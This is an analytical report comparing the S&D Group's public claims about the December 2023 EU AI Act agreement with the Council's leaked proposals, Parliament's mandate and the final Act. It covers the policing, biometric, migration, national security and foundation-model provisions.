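# The S&D Group's assessment of the December 2023 agreement on the EU AI Act

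## The AI Act, the S&D Group and the negotiations of 6–8 December 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on its main terms late on 8 December 2023, after about 36 hours of talks in Brussels. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (the S&D Group), the centre-left group in Parliament, was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. The group's statement on the deal, *S&Ds lead the way to world's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him calling the agreement "a great victory for all of us". How accurate that description is depends mostly on the terms for policing, borders and national security, where Parliament and the governments disagreed most.

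### What the Act regulates

The Act works much like product safety law. A company must meet the Act's rules before it offers an AI system in the EU, and riskier systems face stricter rules. *Marathon talks in Brussels fail to reach deal on EU AI Act* (Liboreiro, 2023) describes four tiers. The Act bans systems of unacceptable risk, such as "social scoring", the rating of citizens by their behaviour. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores university exams, can go on sale only after a conformity assessment and registration in an EU database, and national authorities supervise them afterwards. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must meet basic transparency requirements, while minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, face no new requirements.

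Much of the December bargaining was about the boundaries between tiers. A police tool that moves from the banned tier to the high-risk tier becomes lawful, subject to conditions.

General-purpose models, also called foundation models, fit the tiers badly because a model like the one behind ChatGPT has no single use to classify. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for them. Parliament added an article on them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

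### How the law is made, and who negotiated

An EU law like the AI Act needs the approval of both Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate and adopt laws. Each institution first adopts a position, which the Council did in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023 (Radel-Cormann, 2024, *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*). Small teams from the two institutions then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, with the Commission present. Any agreement they reach is provisional. Experts finalise the legal wording, and Parliament and the Council then vote on it.

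Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the liberal group Renew, led the negotiations for Parliament as co-rapporteurs. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member, was the S&D Group's shadow rapporteur. Another Socialist, Ibán García del Blanco, negotiated for the Legal Affairs Committee on matters such as transparency and human oversight, according to Estrella Durá, a fellow member of the Spanish Socialist delegation. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation, spoke for the Council because Spain held its rotating presidency until the end of the month. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, represented the Commission.

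The S&D Group therefore had ties to both sides of the negotiations. Artigas served in a government led by the Spanish Socialists, the party of the group's president, Iratxe García Pérez.

### The disputes before the last round

In November 2023 the talks almost broke down over general-purpose models. The privacy professionals' association IAPP (2023) reported that at a technical meeting on 10 November, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked for the planned rules to be withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, was in the room, and in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* he put the law's chances at that moment at "maybe 0% or 10%".

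France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules, with no sanctions at the start. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, wrote that they were concerned about European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Parliament was united against them, and its members objected that this approach would exempt the most powerful AI and leave the burden of the law on smaller firms.

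On policing, Parliament's mandate was to ban live facial recognition and similar techniques in public places, while the governments wanted exceptions for tracking criminals and countering threats. Benifei told the IAPP's November conference that Parliament "can't concede too much on law enforcement". According to Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook's law enforcement section*, he and Tudorache had already accepted two exceptions to the ban in a compromise document, for finding victims of listed serious crimes and for locating suspects. They held to a narrower national security exemption than France and several other countries wanted.

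The Spanish presidency sent its own text on policing to the member states' ambassadors on 24 November. The ambassadors approved a revised mandate for the final round on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. With European elections due in June 2024, failure in December could have delayed the law by a year or more.

### The two sessions

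The timetable of the negotiations is well established, but much less is known about what people said inside the room. Lawmakers leaving the first session gave no details, citing confidentiality, and accounts of who held which position rest on leaks and unnamed participants, who did not always agree with one another. After the first session, one participant told Table.Media (*Trilogue on AI Act goes into extra time*, 2023) that no issue remained open, and another vehemently denied it.

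The talks began on Wednesday 6 December at about 3 p.m. *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023) reports that minutes earlier Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator, spoke by video link at a public event. He said that Parliament would have to make "some openings" to the Council's requests for exceptions, and that he wanted independent supervision in return "so that the state does not control itself".

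The two sides spent much of the first night on general-purpose models and reached agreement on them. Developers of all such models would have to meet transparency requirements, including providing a summary of the content used for training. Models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations would count as posing "systemic risk", and their developers would also have to evaluate them, test their resistance to attack, reduce the risks they found and report serious incidents. The agreement kept the codes of conduct as a supplement to these rules. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" over the Franco-German-Italian one.

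The talks on policing went worse. An official who was present later told journalists that the negotiators, already exhausted, turned to the bans only at about 6 a.m. They stopped at about 1 p.m. on Thursday, after 22 hours. One participant told Reuters that people needed sleep before they could reassess the texts. Euractiv gave a more political reason in a newsletter reposted by the Portuguese consumer-law association apDC, *AI Act, Product Liability Directive, Platform Workers' Rulebook reach political agreement* (2024). It reported that the recess came once it was clear that the Spanish presidency's proposal on policing would not find a majority in Parliament. The two reasons could both be true, but if Euractiv was right, Parliament's side had refused the Council's offer and was not merely tired.

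The negotiators met again on Friday at 9 a.m. to discuss bans, policing and national security. They spent the day moving between technical meetings and separate rooms. Biometric identification and the list of banned practices were still unresolved that evening, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. They reached an agreement shortly before midnight. According to Euractiv, the Council obtained a broad national security exemption in exchange for several concessions to Parliament on the bans. Agence Europe presented the outcome as less favourable to Parliament, heading that part of its report "Victory for the EU Council on security issues".

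Euractiv reported that in the week after the agreement, Parliament and the Council still had different understandings of when police would need a judge's permission to search recorded footage for a face.

Published figures for the length of the talks differ by an hour or two. The first session lasted 22 hours and the second nearly 15, a total of about 37, which is the figure in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023). ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023) gives 36 hours, as do Euractiv and Durá, and En Segundos' *Ley mundial regulará la inteligencia artificial* (2023) gives "more than 35". The differences probably come from rounding and from when on Friday night each writer considered the talks to have ended. All these figures exclude the 20-hour break between the sessions, which brings the total time from start to finish to about 57 hours.

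### The Council's paper on bans and policing

The best evidence of what the governments wanted is a document that the German news site netzpolitik.org published in full. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* describes it as a text that the Council presented during the trilogue. It is headed "Prohibitions – final deal". The table compares the document's main points with Parliament's negotiating position.

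| Use of AI | Parliament's position | The Council's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public places | Complete ban | Police may use it to find certain victims, to prevent serious threats, and to find people sought for 19 listed kinds of crime |
| Biometric identification from recordings | Only with a judge's authorisation | High-risk system; the user notifies the authorities |
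| Biometric sorting of people by race, religion, political opinion and similar traits | Ban, except with the person's consent | Ban, except where the trait has a direct link to a specific crime or threat |
| Emotion recognition | Near-complete ban | Ban only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Predictive policing | Ban on systems that use profiles, location or past offences | Ban only on investigating a person solely because of a prediction, with neither reasonable suspicion nor meaningful human assessment |

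The Council attached safeguards to live identification. Police would need a judge's authorisation for each use, though in urgent cases they could start at once and apply within 48 hours. They would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The listed crimes ranged from terrorism and murder to arson and trafficking of cultural goods, and counted only if they carried a maximum sentence of at least four years.

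The Council wanted the Act to leave national security to the member states "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, a phrase broad enough to cover private contractors. It also wanted to remove two uses from the high-risk list: police software that searches large data sets for hidden patterns, and tools that check travel documents at borders. Police and migration authorities would register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database closed to the public. This provision appears near the end of the document in Henning's German version, *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*.

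"Wish list" is a slightly misleading name, because many clauses carry notes on their origin and several of those notes read "draft agreement". One such clause requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. The draft lets police, border and asylum authorities skip that check where the law considers it disproportionate. Parliament's negotiators had apparently accepted that exception before the dispute over the bans came to a head.

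Press reports from the time support the paper's authenticity. On 7 December Baccini wrote that Parliament's negotiators were under pressure to accept the Council's position almost in full, including biometric profiling by race, politics or religion where there was a link to a specific threat. The leaked clause contains nearly the same provision. According to the IAPP, Euractiv called the package "extremely close to the Council position", and Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now called it "an absolute disgrace".

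### The reported split between García Pérez and Benifei

In the same article, Henning cited Euractiv in writing that García Pérez, the S&D Group's president, seemed to have supported the Council's demands for a time, as had Tudorache, while Benifei opposed them. Henning's explanation was that García Pérez's party governed in Madrid and wanted the Spanish presidency to end with a success. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans.

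This evidence is weak because it is a second-hand report qualified by "seems", and the motive is Henning's own interpretation. It is consistent with the other known facts. The presidency's proposal failed because it lacked a majority in Parliament, as one would expect if Benifei and others held out, and García Pérez did have reason to want a deal before the end of December. But those facts would be equally consistent with García Pérez having only urged the negotiators to finish, without backing any particular clause.

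Neither García Pérez nor Benifei has confirmed the story in their published accounts of the law. In the S&D Group's *The Spanish Presidency delivered on our promises to citizens*, from the same month, García Pérez praised the presidency for the AI law and credited "the S&Ds' leadership", without mentioning a disagreement. In *La costruzione dell'AI Act*, Benifei (2025) recalled, without naming any government or colleague, that some member states had insisted on wide exceptions to the bans and that Parliament had firmly rejected them.

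### The governments behind the national security carve-out

More than a year after the deal, the journalists' collective Investigate Europe named some of the governments. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on over 100 documents from the ambassadors' meetings and on interviews with people present at the negotiations. Minutes written at the time are more reliable than a participant's memory, but these cover the Council's internal meetings, not the trilogue, and readers have only the passages that the journalists chose to quote.

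According to the minutes, France's representative told the other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". This was weeks before the Council fixed its position and a year before the final talks. At a later meeting, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden backed the French position. An unnamed source on Parliament's side said the fight over this clause was among the toughest, "and we lost it".

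France also sought exceptions to the bans. On 24 November 2023 its government wrote to the Council that police must remain able to search for a person by a visible sign of religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Later that month France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary asked for a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition. Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban. The governments of France, Greece, Portugal and Italy did not answer the journalists' requests for comment.

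Some of the pressure came from three governments headed by social democratic or socialist prime ministers, whose parties' members of the European Parliament sat in the S&D Group. In October 2023 Spain's ambassador defended predictive policing as "an important tool" for the police. At a meeting on 29 November Denmark argued for limits on the ban on emotion recognition, and Portugal was among the countries that took a similar view.

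## What the S&D Group said it had won and conceded

The S&D Group issued press releases on Parliament's mandate in June 2023, on the December deal, and on Parliament's final vote in March 2024. These are good evidence of what the group valued and wanted voters to know, but not of what the law does. Comparing them shows which claims the group stopped making, although an omission does not prove that the group lost on that point.

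### From the June list to the December list

The S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 14 June 2023, the day Parliament adopted its negotiating position. The group said this position included bans on live facial recognition in public spaces, on predictive policing, and on emotion recognition in areas such as border management, law enforcement and education. It also included a duty to assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights. Employers who wanted to introduce AI would first have to involve the unions, "with a view to reaching an agreement".

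The group's negotiators had defended the bans in plenary the day before, as the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023) records. Benifei said that biometric cameras had no proven benefit for public safety but proven risks of abuse and discrimination, and he promised to fight the Council over them. Vitanov argued against the centre-right European People's Party, which wanted live identification to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks and catch serious criminals. He said its amendments would make the bans "meaningless", because people who wanted to hide from the cameras would find a way and the innocent would suffer. He left little room for exceptions, arguing that "when a technology is flawed, it's flawed no matter who uses it".

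The list the S&D Group published after the December deal was quite different. The table shows both lists beside the one in the group's *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds*, from 13 March 2024.

| Subject | June 2023 | December 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public | Ban | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Predictive policing | Ban | Not mentioned | AI may not predict whether a person might commit a crime |
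| Emotion recognition | Ban in border management, policing and education | Not mentioned | Ban at work and in education |
| Inferring ethnicity, religion or politics from biometric data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Ban |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Duty on companies and authorities | Duty on companies using high-risk systems | Duty on deployers |
| AI at work | Companies must involve unions, aiming at an agreement | Companies must inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk systems | Workers and unions have a right to information |
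| General-purpose AI | The law covers systems like ChatGPT | "Clear rules" for powerful foundation models | Labels on AI-generated content |
| Protection of democracy, the rule of law and the environment | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| AI literacy | Not mentioned | Providers must ensure it among their staff | Not mentioned |
| Right to an explanation and collective redress | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

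None of the three bans from June appears in the December release. The group mentioned predictive policing again in March, so it may have left it out in December only because it had other things to announce. It also mentioned emotion recognition again in March, but its list of settings included the workplace and no longer included border management or policing. It did not mention live facial recognition again, although that was the first item in June.

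The group left the law enforcement exceptions out of its announcement. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's own release on the deal, covers them in a section headed "Law enforcement exemptions", which gives the purposes for which police may identify people in real time and the conditions they must meet. The release also quotes Benifei, so nobody was hiding the exceptions from the public.

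The change on trade unions is easier to interpret. In June Benifei had called the clause "mandatory consultation of trade unions". A company that has to seek an agreement must give the union a chance to influence the decision, but one that only has to inform people can decide first and tell them later, as long as it does so before the system goes into use. The change in how the impact assessment is described probably matters less. The December description omits public authorities, but the word "deployers" in March covers them again.

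The group's claim about foundation models has good support. In November, Benifei rejected the Franco-German-Italian plan for self-regulation because it contained "no incentive to respect self-imposed rules", according to ANSA's *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules* (2023). He wanted obligations backed by sanctions, and the December deal included binding obligations. Breton, who had no particular reason to flatter the Socialists, told Parliament in March 2024 that its rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had initiated these rules.

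However, that credit belongs to more than one group. In June, Tudorache had spoken of an "overwhelming consensus among all political groups" on foundation models. Benifei himself credited the bans differently depending on the audience. He said they had come about "thanks to the Parliament" in a statement that appears in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024), but "thanks to the S&Ds" in the group's release of the same day.

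### The gap the group admitted: AI at work

The December release contains one admission, Benifei's statement that the Act could not fully deal with AI in the workplace and its effect on employment. He called for "specific EU legislation on AI at the workplace".

In an interview with the news site Eunews (Baccini 2024, *Benifei*), Benifei said that the EU does not have full powers over labour matters, so a regulation like the AI Act could not cover everything. He wanted a directive, a type of EU law that each member state implements through its own laws. It could include stricter duties to involve unions and employers' organisations, and rules on safety and mandatory training.

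He also defended the Act's existing protections for workers: the high-risk classification of workplace AI, the ban on emotion recognition at work, and the duty to inform staff. He said Parliament had added all three to the original text, but the Commission's 2021 proposal already classed software for recruiting and managing workers as high-risk.

The limits of EU powers explain only part of the gap. Parliament had put the stronger clause on unions into its mandate, so it evidently believed that an EU regulation could contain one. Benifei did not say when in the negotiations the clause was weakened, or what Parliament got in return. Other members of the group also wanted a further law. Josianne Cutajar, a Maltese member, wrote in March that much more legislation would be necessary in the next parliamentary term, including on civil liability and AI in the workplace.

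### "Without making any concessions"

In the March release, Benifei said that the Socialists and Democrats had defended fundamental rights "in every round of negotiations, and without making any concessions". Taken literally, this means that the group never stopped arguing for strong protection. But he then added "We delivered what we promised!", and most readers would conclude that the group had got what it asked for. The June list shows that it had not, at least on live facial recognition.

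On 15 November, Benifei said that Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights and privacy, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*. But three weeks later, minutes before the final talks, he spoke of "some openings" to the Council.

Vitanov was more candid in the plenary debate on 12 March 2024, the day before the vote, than the group had been in its release. "If there are any shortcomings of this legislation, and there probably are," he said, it was not because Parliament had failed to fight. He did not name them. On biometric identification he claimed "stricter safeguards", whereas the group had claimed a ban nine months earlier. He blamed the Council, contrasting its secrecy with Parliament's public meetings. In his view, it still owed citizens an account of its positions. The next day's release quotes him on pressure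 from industry and "certain member states", but not on any shortcomings.

The group's other contributions in the European Parliament's verbatim record were mostly celebratory. Benifei opened the debate with the bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, on inferring people's ethnicity, religion or politics, and on predicting that a particular person will commit a crime. He then discussed deepfake labelling, copyright and the impact assessment. He did not mention facial recognition, though he had spent a whole passage of his June speech on it.

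García del Blanco said it was a day for congratulations. Christel Schaldemose of Denmark welcomed clear rules, and Rovana Plumb of Romania spoke about transport and small companies. Juan Fernando López Aguilar of Spain listed predictive policing and "indiscriminate" biometric recognition among the banned uses. He had also used the word "indiscriminate" in June, so although it allows for targeted uses, it does not show that he had retreated.

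Five members added written statements. Matjaž Nemec of Slovenia credited the law largely to the S&D Group, Robert Hajšel of Slovakia wrote about labelling AI-generated content, and Miapetra Kumpula-Natri of Finland praised the impact assessment. Apart from her call for further laws, Cutajar wrote about transport and small firms. Carlos Zorrinho of Portugal came closest to a warning. He wrote that the Act was designed for an open and democratic society and would quickly be crushed and manipulated without one. His concern was future governments, and he did not connect it with anything Parliament had given up.

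Members of other groups welcomed the law but acknowledged that Parliament had not got everything it wanted. Svenja Hahn, a German member of Renew, said that Parliament had been unable to persuade the member states to accept a ban on live biometric surveillance, though it had secured important legal hurdles. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens said the law was weaker than Parliament had wished, but much better than no law.

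### Benifei's case that it was still a victory

Benifei named the loss himself three days later, when Baccini asked him in the Eunews interview whether governments might make extensive use of the exceptions. Parliament "had to be open" to some uses of biometric identification to reach an agreement, he said, and the result was not the total ban it had voted for. He nevertheless called it "objectively" a victory for Parliament. (The interview was in Italian, and Eunews published this wording in translation.)

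Benifei argued that the final text restricted the police much more than the Commission's proposal had, and was close to Parliament's position and "very far from the wishes of the Council". Police could use the exceptions only on a magistrate's decision, with supervision by the data protection authority and immediate notification. As he read it, the terrorism exception was also narrow, because police could use it only if an attack had already happened or was certain and imminent, and not to look for potential terrorists. He expected abuses to be recognisable, so that the courts could stop them.

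Italy's interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, had begun experiments with live biometric cameras and predictive systems, and Benifei said these would have to stop six months after the Act took effect. In December Benifei had told ANSA that governments wanting more freedom to monitor and profile citizens, including Italy's, had met "an insurmountable wall". He led the European Parliament delegation of the Democratic Party, which was in opposition in Rome, so he had a domestic reason to present the outcome as a defeat for the Italian government.

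The result on live identification was a loss compared with Parliament's mandate, as Benifei accepted. It is also hard to see a gain over the paper that the Council presented during the talks. That paper already required a judge's authorisation, and it listed the same three purposes for live identification as Parliament's own release on the deal, although the release narrows the prevention of threats to a "specific and present" terrorist threat.

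Benifei's case is stronger on recorded footage. The Council's paper would have required police only to notify the authorities of searches of such footage, whereas the deal, as Parliament described it, let police search only for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime.

In his 2025 article, Benifei acknowledged another compromise. Parliament had wanted a strong European authority to supervise AI, but the negotiators settled on an AI Office inside the Commission, which he called a first step.

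### National security and migration

Neither the group's December 2023 release nor its March 2024 release mentions national security or migration. Parliament's release on the deal omits them too. The group's speeches and written statements of 12 March, and Benifei's published interviews and article, do not describe the national security carve-out or the migration exemptions as concessions. No other known group document or speech by an S&D member does either.

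Estrella Durá, the Spanish Socialist member, wrote in a summary of the deal on her website that the Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses, "as these are not EU competences". By her account, there was nothing to concede, because the EU had no power to regulate these uses. But the two sides had argued for months over how wide the exclusion should be, so the limits on EU powers don't fully explain the exclusion they agreed on.

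On migration, S&D member Birgit Sippel, who coordinated the group's work on civil liberties, called for deleting a clause while Parliament was still preparing its position. The clause initially kept the EU's central information systems outside the Act, including the Visa Information System and Eurodac, the database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. Sippel called it a "loophole" in remarks that Patrick Breyer, a German member who sat with the Greens, published on his website. The group's later releases do not mention the clause.

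Others did raise migration in the March debate. Cornelia Ernst of The Left criticised the lack of bans on AI in migration and border control. Jean-Lin Lacapelle of the far-right Identity and Democracy group was pleased that Parliament had rejected what he called the left's attempt to ban AI that forecasts irregular border crossings. When Benifei spoke again at the end of the debate, he talked about investment, supercomputers and the Italian government's failure to fund AI, and did not respond to Ernst or Lacapelle.

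The harsher accounts of these terms come from outside the group. A statement by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, described "a parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities. An anonymous interviewee told Maggiore and colleagues that Parliament had lost the fight over national security, but nothing in the published interview connects that person with the S&D Group.

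## The group's claims compared with the text of the law

Parliament's mandate was a set of amendments to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Members adopted it on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. It never became law because the position Parliament adopted in March 2024 replaced it, but it is still the clearest record of what Parliament wanted before the final negotiations.

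The table compares the S&D Group's main claims with the mandate the European Parliament published and with the final Act, Regulation 2024/1689. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the Act as it stood before the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it.

| The group's claim | Parliament's mandate | The Act as published in 2024 |
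|---|---|---|
| Companies using high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights | Duty on all deployers of listed high-risk systems, except in critical infrastructure (Article 29a) | Duty on public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance (Article 27) |
| Providers must ensure AI literacy among their staff | Providers and deployers must take measures to ensure it (Article 4b) | The same, but only "to their best extent" (Article 4) |
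| Employers must inform workers and their representatives | Employers must also consult the representatives, aiming at an agreement (Article 29(5a)) | Employers must inform both (Article 26(7)) |
| The law protects democracy, the rule of law and the environment | Part of the law's purpose and of the duties on foundation models (Articles 1 and 28b) | Part of the law's purpose (Article 1) |
| Clear rules for powerful foundation models | Extensive duties on all foundation models (Article 28b) | Basic duties on most models, strict ones on the most powerful (Articles 51–55) |
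| AI may not predict whether a person might commit a crime | Ban on predictions from profiling or personality traits, including location and past crimes (Article 5(1)(da)) | Ban on predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits (Article 5(1)(d)) |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | Ban there and in policing and border management (Article 5(1)(dc)) | Ban at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions (Article 5(1)(f)) |
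| Ban on live facial recognition (claimed only in June 2023) | Complete ban in public places (Article 5(1)(d)) | Ban on police use, with three exceptions (Article 5(1)(h)) |

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

The S&D Group attributed this duty to "companies using high-risk AI systems", but Article 27 covers far fewer companies. A supermarket chain that uses AI to rank job applicants is using a high-risk system but does not have to assess it. A private clinic that uses AI to prioritise emergency patients probably does, since Recital 96 lists healthcare, education, social services and housing among the services that bring private companies under the duty.

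The mandate also set stricter requirements for the assessment. A deployer that found no way to reduce the risks could not have used the system. Larger deployers would have had to consult bodies such as equality and consumer protection agencies and give them six weeks to reply. Neither rule is in the Act. It requires deployers to describe the risks, their human oversight and what they will do if harm occurs, and then to notify the national market surveillance authority.

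Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis with Access Now, EDRi and other groups, criticises the Act for not requiring deployers to decide whether a risk is acceptable or to try to prevent it. That is a fair reading of Article 27, although Article 9 separately requires providers to reduce risks when they design a system. Member states may also be free to require more of their own authorities, as *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues.

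The assessment is still a real gain, because the Commission's proposal did not include one.

### AI literacy, workers and the definition of high risk

The group accurately described the duty to inform workers. The stronger clause in Parliament's mandate would have required consultation under the EU's 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees. A national parliament could restore the stronger rule, because Article 2(11) allows member states to protect workers better than the Act does.

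The AI literacy duty is broader than the group said but also weaker. It applies to deployers as well as providers, so it covers ordinary companies that use AI. But both only have to do their best, a qualification that the mandate did not contain.

The reference to democracy, the rule of law and the environment has less practical effect than the group's statement suggests. Parliament's mandate would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce risks to all three. The Act includes them in its statement of purpose, but Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

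The duties to inform workers and to assess effects on rights apply only if a system is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, and so does not count as high-risk. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system. The Commission's proposal had treated every listed use as high-risk. Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* calls the change a "structural loophole" and notes that Parliament's own Legal Service had criticised it. However, a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, which should cover most software that ranks applicants or rates employees.

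### General-purpose models

The claim about foundation models is the best supported, since the Commission had proposed no rules for them. Article 53 requires developers to document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

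Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be in this category. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold as technology develops. Article 55 contains the duties agreed in December on testing, risk reduction and incident reporting, and also requires protection against cyberattacks.

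The mandate had no threshold and would have required every developer of a foundation model, open-source or not, to reduce foreseeable risks, check its data for bias, limit energy use and register the model. The Act does not impose those duties on most developers. But it goes further than the mandate's article on foundation models in two respects. It adds incident reporting for the most powerful models, and it requires the public summary to cover all training content, not just copyrighted material.

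In AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act deal*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin-based watchdog, welcomed the decision not to leave large models to self-regulation. But he called the rules "rather minimal" and doubted they deserved to be called a compromise.

### Predicting crime

The S&D Group's claim in March 2024 that AI would not be able to predict whether a person might commit a crime is too broad. The law bans such predictions when they are based "solely" on profiling. For example, police may not use software that rates a man as a likely burglar from only his age, address and debts. If they already have evidence linking him to a burglary, they may use AI to help assess his involvement. Software that predicts offending from more than profiling is on the high-risk list, so police may use it under conditions.

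Parliament's mandate did not contain "solely", and it covered predictions about groups as well as individuals. The European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* describes the final ban as "significantly weaker" and notes that it omits software that predicts where crimes will happen. Parliament's version might not have banned all such software either, because it too dealt with assessments of people. The Commission had proposed no ban on predicting crime.

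### Remote biometric identification

The Act differs most from Parliament's mandate on live identification. Parliament had deleted all three exceptions in the Commission's proposal. It had also deleted the words that limited the ban to law enforcement, so the ban would have applied to private companies and every public authority. The Act restores both the exceptions and the limit. Shops and stadiums therefore fall outside the ban, although data protection law still restricts what they can do.

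Police may use live identification for three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

A member state must first pass a law permitting such use, and it may choose a stricter law or none. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system. A judge or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use, though in urgent cases police can start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours. They may search only for the person they are targeting, and may not take a decision that harms someone based only on a match.

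In March 2024, Benifei described these limits as tighter than they are. The terrorism exception in Article 5 covers "genuine and foreseeable" threats as well as certain and imminent attacks. The authorising body also does not have to be a court.

Breton called the result "a full ban…with only three exceptions". Access Now replied that a ban with three exceptions was a guidebook for using the technology. Benifei defended the final text as restricting the police much more than the Commission's proposal did, and he is correct on this clause. The proposal used the longer list of crimes from the European arrest warrant and covered those with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Compared with the Council's December paper, the Act has a slightly shorter list of crimes and halves the time police have to apply for authorisation in urgent cases.

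*EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) summarises Parliament's mandate as allowing searches of recorded footage only to prosecute serious crimes and only after a judge had agreed. Article 26(10) requires police who are looking for a suspect or a convicted person to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time, which is a common reason for searching footage, if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

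Parliament's description of the December deal limited these searches to serious crimes, but the published article refers to any criminal offence. Amnesty International and its partners argued that this sets a lower threshold than existing data protection law. The article leaves that law in force, so police should still have to meet its stricter tests. The rule is also tougher than the Council's December paper, which provided only for notification.

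### Emotion recognition

The Act leaves policing and border management out of the ban on emotion recognition that Parliament had proposed. Access Now attributed the change to pressure from member states and said it treated migrants and already marginalised people as less worthy of protection. It also warned that a school or employer might use the safety exception by presenting "aggression detection" software as a safety measure. Companies already sell such software, and it labels images of Black men as more aggressive than those of white men.

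The Commission's proposal had again been weaker, with no ban on emotion recognition at all. AlgorithmWatch criticised the exceptions but acknowledged that the final list of bans was considerably longer than the Commission's.

### Police and migration authorities

Elsewhere the Act applies to police and migration authorities, but with lighter duties. Article 49(4) requires less information about their high-risk systems in biometrics, law enforcement and migration than about other high-risk systems, and puts it in a part of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Amnesty International objected that people affected, journalists and researchers would not learn that an authority was using such a system. When a provider decides under Article 6(3) that a police or border tool is not high-risk, the tool is also registered in the closed section, so outsiders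 cannot challenge the decision.

Article 14(5) keeps the two-person check on biometric matches and the December draft's waiver for police, border and asylum authorities. Either EU or national law can provide it. The waiver removes the check where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Under Article 111, AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases, such as Eurodac and the Schengen Information System, have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they are in service before 2 August 2027. The bans apply to them earlier. Amnesty International and its partners said the delay gave authorities "plenty of time to normalise" surveillance technology. It seems less exceptional given that other public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. It is also an improvement on the full exclusion that Sippel had called a loophole.

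The high-risk list became weaker than the Commission's because it leaves out the two uses that the Council wanted to remove in its December paper: police software for finding hidden patterns and tools that check travel documents.

Amnesty International and its partners went further and said that none of the bans "meaningfully apply" to migration. This is an overstatement, because the bans on social scoring and on scraping faces from the internet contain no exemption for border authorities. The missing protections were also not all concessions that Parliament made in the negotiations. Access Now noted that Parliament itself had been reluctant to ban the most dangerous migration systems.

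### The national security carve-out

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes and, as the Council had wanted, the exclusion applies regardless of who operates them. Both an intelligence service and a private contractor that runs surveillance software for it are therefore exempt. *Recital 24*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that the exclusion covers private entities.

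Benifei's comparison with the Commission's proposal does not favour the agreement on this point, because the Act exempts more than the proposal did. The proposal exempted only AI for exclusively military purposes, and Parliament's mandate left that clause unchanged. The EU treaties do leave national security to the member states, as Durá said, so some exclusion would have applied regardless of the Act's wording.

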